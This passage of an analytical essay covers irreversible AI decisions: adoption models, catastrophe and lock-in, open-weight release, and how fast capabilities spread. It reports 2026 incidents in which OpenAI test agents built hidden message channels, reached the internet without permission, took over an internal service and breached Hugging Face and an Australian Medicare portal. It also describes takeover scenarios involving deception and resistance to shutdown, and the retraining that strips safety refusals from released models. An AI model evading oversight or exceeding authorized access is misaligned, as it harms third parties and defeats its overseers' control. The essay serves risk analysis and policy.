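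The assumption that learning is proportional to adoption matters just as much. It means that the best adoption share in the irreversible case is never between zero and 41 percent, so small pilots are never worthwhile. But suppose a pilot covering 10 percent of possible adoption had an even chance of revealing harm. At a 40 percent probability of harm, the pilot would have an expected payoff of 0.12 even if it could never be undone, whereas under proportional learning the best choice is no adoption. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a commentary for general readers, Gans recommends small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. That advice is sound if small experiments are more likely to reveal harm than their size alone would imply. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles arrive at a related policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which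 a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

The kind of learning that applies probably depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works for drugs and building materials, because they behave much the same in use as in the laboratory. He expects it to work less well where people change their behavior in response to AI. For example, a trial might show that students cheat with a language model without showing how schools and students would adapt over several years. If a laboratory can reproduce a danger, there is little reason to spread the technology to find it. In Gans's version of lab learning, the prospect of information never speeds up adoption, and it slows adoption only when adoption is irreversible and the planner would otherwise go ahead.

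### A limit on the speed of scaling

A regulator will usually have to deal with both kinds of learning at once, and with companies that know more than it does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology, by developing it or deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back. The firm learns from scaling and from the passage of time. It may care less than society about harm, or gain more than society from success. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

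In Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution, the regulator uses only its own information to work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. That path becomes a cap, which the firm may scale up to at each date without penalty but may not exceed. New information determines how far the cap rises next. In Gans's irreversible example with a 30 percent probability of harm, such a cap would allow 59 percent of full adoption in the first period. It would then rise to 100 percent if no harm appeared and stay at 59 percent if harm did.

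They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator has to allow for a firm that knows no more than the regulator does. Against such a firm, no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path, so the value of that path is the most any rule can guarantee. The cap never does worse than this. If the firm always scales up to the cap, it follows the regulator's path exactly. If it stops short, it has either learned something unfavorable or decided to wait for more news. The firm is keener than society to scale up, so when even the firm prefers to hold back, society does at least as well on average as it would have on the regulator's path.

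Because the firm can't undo scaling, holding back has option value, as preserving the redwood forest did. Taxing scaling without capping it doesn't give the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that any rule that gives this guarantee must include the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may alter its behavior to influence the next set.

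The guarantee holds for a regulator who is ignorant about the firm, but the regulator still needs a probability of harm and some idea of how quickly information about the technology will arrive. The model allows for a firm that feels a social harm less than everyone else does, but not for one that profits from the harm, such as the social media platform in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, which makes money from AI disinformation. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

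### The missing estimate

None of the three models estimates how reversible any real AI commitment is. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out any reduction in scale. Gans works with the two extremes and does not model why adoption might be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a probability of 50 percent and cite no evidence for it. Their main illustration is a conjecture that schools may be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning. They acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their model.

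A rough estimate would often be enough. In the first worked example, a sector with a 5 percent chance of being stuck should adopt and one with an 80 percent chance should wait, and refining either figure is unlikely to change that. A more precise estimate is worth the effort only when the chance is near the 24 percent limit.

People can also lower a sector's chance of being stuck, for instance by keeping trained staff and a working alternative, as the hospital in the first section would have needed to do. At the values in that example, lowering the chance by ten percentage points reduces the sector's expected yearly loss by an amount equal to 8.5 percent of its yearly output with the old technology. A fallback that costs less than this would be worth maintaining at first, though its value would fall as years passed without a disaster. But the models contain no evidence on how easily any sector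 could stop using AI, and without it nobody can tell whether a particular fallback would lower the chance that much.

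## Catastrophe and the permanent loss of human control

The economists' models of AI adoption assume that people will still be able to limit the damage. A catastrophe could kill those people or take away their power to decide anything, which would make the unrecoverable share 100 percent.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would meet this definition, and so would a tyranny that people could never remove. A war that killed billions would not meet it if the survivors could rebuild. Ord's definition depends on whether people can recover, which the unrecoverable share also measures.

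The definition leaves open how unlikely recovery has to be. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the whole world, has only a 1 percent chance of ever falling, and then does fall. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, distinguishes defining a catastrophe ex post, by what happens, from defining it ex ante, by the prospects at the time. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only on the ex ante definition, because it destroyed almost all of the world's prospects even though the world, by extraordinary luck, later recovered. People choosing precautions can't know how things will turn out, so they have to date the loss from when the chance of recovery collapses.

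### Four routes to a permanent loss

**Extinction** is permanent. AI could contribute to it if attackers used AI to develop a biological weapon, or if AI systems pursued goals incompatible with human survival. The closing date, the last day on which anyone could still stop the cause, may fall well before most of the deaths. In an epidemic, for example, it could pass before doctors recognized the disease.

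**A sudden takeover by AI systems** is the scenario most writing on AI catastrophe describes. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. Whatever their goals, these systems would have a reason to stop people from switching them off, and they could run as copies on many computers. The closing date is the last day people could still shut down or correct every copy. Nobody would notice that day passing if the systems were hiding their goals.

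**A small group could also use AI to seize power** and keep it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even autocratic governments have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so at least some acquiescence from the public. A ruler whose army, police and civil service consisted of AI systems would need much less of it. The chance to prevent such a takeover ends when the group no longer needs the cooperation of anyone who might refuse, which could be some time before it uses its power openly.

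Dictators die, and their successors often change course. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do roughly all the mental work that people do, could remove this limit on how long a regime's goals last. Human institutions drift partly because each generation reinterprets what the founders wanted, and the founders can no longer answer questions. Error-correcting copies can preserve a digital record of someone's values exactly. AGI systems could apply the record to new situations, and other systems could check them against the stored original and replace any that had drifted.

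Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if it were strong enough to defend itself. That condition is demanding, because it requires the backing of most of the world's economic and military power. They claim that such an institution is feasible, but not that anyone is likely to build it. The mechanism doesn't require bad intentions, so a well-meaning coalition could lock in its own mistakes just as firmly.

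**Gradual disempowerment** does not require a coup or a plot among machines. Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. About 60 percent of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of that output. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work instead, people lose that income, and their influence over the economy shrinks unless governments redistribute income.

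But governments would be under pressure as well. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labor. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes redistribution harder. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Destructive ideologies used to be limited by their need for living followers, but an ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not have that limit.

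Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off and may grow richer but lose their say over how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and eventually necessities, because AI-run businesses can outbid them. One could lead to the other. In the simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues illustrate, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. A government that relied on falling wages as a warning would therefore see no sign of trouble for most of the transition.

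The closing date is the last point at which companies and states still need enough from people, such as work, taxes and military service, for people to force a change of course. This date could differ between countries and institutions. Ordinary commercial dependence on AI is less severe than losing this leverage.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could reduce demand for what AI produces, or lead voters to elect politicians who restrict AI, and either could stop the process partway. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that any firm or country that holds back falls behind its competitors. They don't estimate how quickly these incentives would work or how often people would manage to resist them.

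### The point of no return

Each of these closing dates falls before the catastrophe itself, possibly by years. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Kokotajlo thinks this day might come years before familiar milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of world output in four years.

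Kokotajlo describes three ways in which it could be too late while people are still nominally in charge:

- A developer is about to deploy a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, and rivals will soon be able to build their own. Stopping the first developer would then gain very little time.
- Narrower AI systems have spread through the economy. They speed up progress faster than safety research can keep up, and economic and political pressure rules out a change of course.
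- AI tools for persuasion have split the public into hostile camps that can no longer discuss the danger seriously.

The last two cases need not look like catastrophes, and the economy could be booming. Kokotajlo concedes that influence might fade over several years rather than vanish in a day. If so, the closing date is a period in which each year's effort achieves less than the last, until almost nothing works.

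This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for warning signs before acting. A sign is useful only if it leaves enough time before the closing date to recognize it, agree on a response and carry it out. Suppose recognition takes six months, legislation eighteen months and implementation a year. A warning that came two years before the closing date would be a year too late, even if nobody misread it. Governments could shorten the delay by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a specified sign appears. In this example, only recognition and implementation would remain, and the same warning would leave six months to spare.

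### How long the 2026 incidents took to discover

Real response times are available from two cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions) went beyond what their developer had authorized. In June 2026, an agent from the US company OpenAI that was researching government spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, other agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

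OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says Hugging Face's systems were compromised from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that the platform had detected and removed an intruder but did not know whose agents were responsible. The Australian dates come mainly from government documents summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

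| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| The victim detects the intrusion | By July 16 | Only after OpenAI's message |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely source | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI informs the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Containment | By July 16 at Hugging Face, July 20 at OpenAI | Portal offline on September 15 |
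| The public learns of it | July 16, and of OpenAI's role on July 21 | September 24 |

Both companies acted quickly once their staff understood what was happening. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and began containing it the next day. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials within days. The agents had already downloaded four private code repositories, a loss that could not be reversed but was small compared with what the platform holds.

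OpenAI took much longer to discover the problem than to repair it. By its account, employees first saw agents using an improvised message channel and reaching the internet without permission around May 26, 55 days before the containment. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service. It shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8 agents had found another way out. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was, although other employees had seen it weeks earlier.

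Some of the problems also persisted after the fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that training had in some cases rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, which can reinforce the habit. The agents that built the second message channel had been in training while the first was open, so closing the first did not undo whatever they had learned from it. In a separate run, another model used access material that earlier agents had left behind.

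The response to the Australian breach was slower. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, during a review it began because of the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. OpenAI took another 29 days to email a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents breached Medicare systems* reports that the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The agency took five more days to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline, so the portal remained exposed for 88 days after the breach. Australia's investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

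OpenAI also changed its description of the damage. It said in its September 10 email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement, summarized in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), said that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI has found no sign that anyone's medical records were accessed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, so there may be other cases.

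Neither incident came close to a takeover. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to complete the tasks it had set them, on computers it controlled and could shut down. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, developers could discover such incidents much sooner by running the same safeguards during tests. But the two cases undermine the assumption that a developer will recognize a warning when it sees one. OpenAI had full authority over its own systems and still took almost eight weeks to get from the first sighting to containment. Governments are slower to respond. The Australian government, which was already considering dedicated AI safety legislation, expects to introduce it in 2027.

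### Adding up a small yearly risk

A risk that seems tolerable for one year may be intolerable over thirty. If the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of one within thirty years is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30).

Suppose a precaution would halve the yearly risk. If governments adopt it now, the thirty-year risk falls from 26 to 14 percent, but if they wait ten years, it falls only to 18 percent. The delay adds about four percentage points of risk that no later effort can remove.

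Nobody knows the yearly risk of catastrophe, and a run of safe years can be weak evidence about it. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years is 23 percent. Ten years without one would raise the probability that the risk is zero only from 50 to 55 percent.

Ord's estimate, reported in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), covers all causes, not only AI. Spread evenly over the century, one in six is about 0.18 percent a year, or 5 percent over thirty years. The risk from AI is unlikely to be spread evenly, though. It may be concentrated in the years when systems first become capable enough to cause a catastrophe and people have had little practice controlling them.

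### Objections and replies

Many people consider these scenarios too speculative to put a date on, and some proponents partly agree. Holden Karnofsky made long-lasting lock-in part of his case that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on the blog Cold Takes, he calls it one of the weakest parts and his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Expert estimates vary widely. Acemoglu and Lensman used a survey whose median estimate of existential risk was 10 percent. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how an AI takeover could happen by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. It judged early in the year that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause one, though they were improving in relevant areas.

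The reply is that a decision about timing needs only rough odds. Suppose a precaution takes four years to put in place, and a skeptic sees a 2 percent chance that the closing date falls within four years and a 4 percent chance that it falls within six. Waiting two years to start would then raise the chance of being too late from 2 percent to 4 percent. In practice, refusing to name any date means assuming that it is far off. The objection still matters when a precaution costs money. Odds this uncertain can justify monitoring and emergency plans, but, as in Pindyck's pollution example, a permanent measure is harder to justify than a reversible one.

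Another objection is that people usually recover from catastrophes. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe rebuilt. Ord infers from humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries that natural causes have at most a small chance of ending it in any one century. If that risk were 1 percent per century, humanity would have had about a two in a billion chance of surviving this long. At Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century, the chance is 82 percent.

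But this record covers hazards that were present throughout those centuries, which excludes advanced AI. Plague survivors were also free to rebuild, whereas a hostile AI system or a regime with an automated army would prevent recovery. The record is therefore a good reason to expect people to recover from an AI-related accident that leaves them in charge, such as a long failure of power or payment systems. It is much weaker evidence that they would recover from a loss of control.

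The last objection, that people have reversed seizures of power before, has much historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in public education because they needed capable workers, and democracy followed within two generations. They also accept that abusive systems of the past eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. But they argue that these corrections worked because the systems needed people. A government that no longer needs educated workers has no such reason to educate the citizens who might later replace it.

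That reply applies only to the extent that AI has replaced people. As long as armies, tax offices and power plants still depend on many employees, past reversals are good evidence that people could reverse another seizure of power. The evidence weakens as those jobs disappear, and governments can count them far more reliably than they can forecast a takeover.

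## Deciding whether to release model weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights knows to the hour when the decision will become irreversible, because it chooses when to upload the file, whereas nobody can say in advance when it will become too late to prevent an AI takeover.

### What publication gives up

As long as a developer runs a model only on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, correct the model for everyone at once, or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

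*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. People download it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, or over 4,000 times an hour. Many of these are probably repeat or automated downloads, but even at a hundredth of that rate, strangers would make about 40 copies in the first hour. Each copy can be copied again, and the developer can't recall any of them.

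The developer can't repair the copies either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company hosting a model can give every user a fix at once, while a fix for published weights works only where people choose to install it. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install the fix. The developer also can't see what people do with the model on their own machines or cut off their access.

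Withholding a model's weights has option value because the developer can still publish them later, and publication is irreversible.

### Theft of the weights

A company that offers a model through its own servers can withdraw it only while nobody else has the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company can't take the copy back. If the company doesn't detect the theft, it won't know that it can no longer withdraw the model.

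Theft is less harmful than publication if the thief keeps the weights private, since fewer people can misuse them. Theft also brings none of the benefits of openness. If the thief posts the weights online, the model is fully released without the developer having chosen to release it. A developer that intends to withhold a model therefore needs strong security from the day the weights exist, which is well before launch.

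The same problem limits sending the weights only to approved users. Each user holds a complete copy, so a single leak could make the weights public. A developer could instead distribute most of the model and keep a few layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that researchers don't yet know how much harder this is with large ones.

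### How long safeguards last

Some safeguards, such as filters that check requests and answers, sit outside the model, and anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues find that even methods designed to resist this have held up in independent tests for only several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training. Only one person needs the skill to undo this safety training. Tse and colleagues note that this person can publish the altered model, which people with much less expertise can then run.

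A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms. In the stricter version, they discarded all flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

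The filtered models knew little about the removed subject and did as well as before on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

Someone who can run 10,000 training steps can usually run more, so the step count is not much of a barrier. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be scarcer. The biology test set they used was part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would stop a casual misuser, but probably not a government or a well-funded group. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with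 the question. The experiment also covered fairly small models, which answered multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) partly resolves the doubt about size, reporting that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did about as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Frontier models are far larger, however, and Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms,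 and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. It was still unclear whether filtering also becomes more effective as these models grow.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviors. A model can produce insults without any specialist knowledge, so removing insulting text from its training data does little to prevent them. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list it as unresolved.

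Before training begins, possibly a year before anyone discusses release, a developer must also decide whether to filter the training text, because a developer that wants a filtered model after training on unfiltered text has to start again. It could train two versions, publish the filtered one, and offer the other to trusted users through its servers.

### The file is permanent, but the danger may not be

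Published weights can't be recalled, but the harm people can do with them changes over time. A model that finds flaws in today's web browsers becomes less dangerous once browser makers have fixed those flaws. The danger the weights add can also shrink because equally capable tools become common. In that case the world is no safer, but deleting every copy of the weights would no longer help much.

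Some harms from releasing model weights do not fade quickly. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Newer image models don't make the old ones less suitable for that purpose, and defenders have no flaw to fix.

The danger can also grow after release, as people get more out of a model through further training and longer reasoning, and as computers get cheaper. The smallest version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is too much for ordinary laptops now, but a developer can't count on that remaining true for as long as copies of the weights exist.

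How soon a capability becomes common depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which two organizations measured in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when no model was clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in its analysis of 2023 to 2025.

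*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity skills. It estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulation had no active defenders, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has fewer tests of this kind.

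Epoch's figure is probably too low. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance, and requiring a higher score would lengthen the lag to six months. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practice on. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The most capable closed models are also sometimes not on the market.

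The lag also varies widely between models. A joint British and American evaluation, summarized in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking. But *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the Chrome browser, the model built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights in late August, so the lag on this one benchmark was under five months. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones.

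### What a developer gains by holding back

Suppose a developer could publish the weights of its best model today, and a rival is certain to publish an equal model in four months. Defenders can already use the developer's model through its servers to look for weaknesses, and they need some number of months to fix what they find. Until they finish, anyone with the weights can exploit the weaknesses that remain. The times in this table are invented.

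| Time defenders need | Exposure if published today | Exposure if held back | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None | 100% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months | 33% |
| 5 years | 60 months | 56 months | 7% |

Withholding weights is therefore most useful against dangers that defenders can deal with quickly. A four-month delay could matter a great deal for software flaws but very little for a weakness that takes new hospitals or vaccine factories to fix. If the lag were eight months, the developer would avoid 67 percent of the exposure in the twelve-month case. But if defenders wait for an open-weight model to appear before starting work, the delay only postpones the exposure without shortening it.

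The rival's plans are usually uncertain, too. If there is an even chance that it publishes after four months, and otherwise nobody does so within the year, holding back avoids an average of eight months of exposure in the twelve-month case (half of four plus half of twelve). A developer that assumes someone else will publish anyway counts only the four months. If several developers assume this, they can also make it true by publishing their own weights in response.

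The prospect of a rival's release reduces both the benefits and the harm of publishing. If an equal open-weight model is four months away, publishing today gives researchers and small companies the model four months earlier than they would have had it, and does the same for criminals. People often cite the rival's release as a reason to publish, but the developer still has to judge whether four months of benefits outweigh four months of harm. The rival's plans do matter to the developer's own business, since being first may win it customers for years, but that isn't a gain for the public.

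The calculation also changes for a developer already behind the closed frontier, as most publishers of open weights are. For such a developer, the relevant interval is the time until the next open-weight model of equal ability, which may be much less than four months. Neither Epoch nor AISI measured that interval.

### The case for release

Supporters of open weights object to treating publication mainly as a danger. Researchers who study how models work internally often need the weights, and access through a company's servers doesn't provide them. Casper and colleagues say the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. AISI also uses open weights for some of its work. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its model, which they can't do thoroughly if the developer decides what they see.

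Open weights also let small companies build on a model without spending heavily on training, hospitals run one without sending patient records elsewhere, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect adapt one themselves. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread influence over AI beyond a few wealthy companies and countries. People who worry that a small group could use AI to seize power have some reason to want capable models to be widely available.

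Releasing weights is appealing partly because it is permanent. AISI mentions that open-weight models give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. Customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could have kept working if they had held their own copies. But the US government could not then have enforced the order to block foreign nationals.

### The test of marginal risk

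Defenders of openness have argued since at least 2024 that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out this test that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and found most existing research insufficient to apply it. A few months later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet.

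That advice was based on the models of 2024. Since then, closed developers have reported that their models are approaching thresholds for serious danger, and open-weight models have followed within months. The test is still in use, and Tse and colleagues apply it to decide how much evaluation a release needs. They recommend the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed ones, standard evaluation for one that equals them, and light measures for one well below them. They also report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

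The estimated marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on what counts as an existing tool. A closed model with monitoring and bans is harder for a criminal to misuse than a downloaded one, even if the two score equally on a benchmark. Comparing scores alone would show no marginal risk, even though publication removes the safeguards that had kept some people from misusing the model.

The baseline also rises with each release. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound even if each looks acceptable. With invented figures, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent (1.05^10 = 1.63), yet each would pass a test that allowed a 5 percent increase. A regulator could prevent this by also measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year.

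### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages. It can let a few outside testers use the model on its servers, then open that service to customers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Every stage before publication is reversible. These stages allow the learning from use that Gans considers valuable, without the permanence that makes full adoption dangerous in his model.

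Tse and colleagues propose three risk zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards, and the developer can publish. The developer should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone and suspend it in the red zone. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, only measures elsewhere in society, such as stronger defenses, can help.

In a recent example, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026 but withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed further work. Z.ai reported that it scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai then widened access through its servers. Z.ai missed its announced date for releasing the weights, Cornelißen reports, and published them on August 28. Tse and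 colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, but Z.ai staff contributed to their framework.

In later tests, Anthropic's researchers weakened the published model's refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact, according to Kumari. Given what is known about such safeguards, two more weeks of work could hardly have prevented this. The delay helped the public mainly insofar as the partners used it to fix flaws in widely used software, and two weeks is much shorter than even the lowest estimate of the lag.

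A stage is worth having only if its results could change the decision. Several signs suggest that a developer published on too little testing:

- It tested the model only in the form it released. Casper and colleagues knew of just one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing what the model could do after hostile retraining.
- It tested the model without search tools or supplied documents, although users will have both.
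- It relied on results from an earlier version after changing the training data, the training methods or the model's ability to use tools.
- It compared the model with closed competitors but not with what an attacker could already obtain.
- Outside auditors had no access to the weights before publication.
- It announced a firm publication date before the results were in, and never said which result would have stopped it.

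Some of these signs are visible before publication, when a regulator or a large customer can still ask for a delay. A developer that skipped a test can run it after publication, and it takes only a day or two, but by then defenders can use the result only to learn what to prepare for.

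## Estimating how fast capability knowledge spreads

A developer that withholds a model's weights stops other people from running that model, but they can still build one like it. To do so they need know-how, which spreads even if nobody publishes or steals a file.

Once a developer shows that a model can do something new, others can catch up in several ways. They learn from the demonstration that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months with OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, even though OpenAI did not publish the training method. When a developer does publish its methods, rivals can copy them directly. Employees who change companies bring what they know, including unwritten details. Rivals can also collect a model's answers and train their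 own model on them, which is called distillation. Because training gets cheaper every year, more people can afford to use methods they already understand.

Nobody can take back capability knowledge once it has spread, because readers can't unlearn a paper and a company that has saved millions of answers from a rival's model keeps them. But developers can slow the spread by publishing less, screening their customers and persuading staff to stay, and governments can limit access to chips. To hide that a capability is possible, a company would have to keep it completely secret, which would prevent the company from selling it.

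### How fast training gets cheaper

Training costs fall because chips improve and developers find better algorithms and data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts images with 93 percent accuracy. Training it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Algorithmic efficiency is the part of this trend that doesn't depend on chips. Suppose better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that takes F operations to train today will then take F/gᵗ after t years. A follower who can afford 1/R of the leader's computation can reproduce the capability after ln R/ln g years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations and a follower with one-hundredth of the leader's budget. Its last column also assumes that the price of computation halves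 every two years, roughly the trend Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | Follower's wait | Wait if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6× | 8 × 10²² | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 20× | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 60× | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

Published estimates would support any of these rows. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about threefold and fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

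The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, C. The paper relates C to training computation, F, by C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability extra computation brings and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, it compares models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, and gets an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

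This result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models in three families. One family alone gives a fourfold gain, and another gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to nine.

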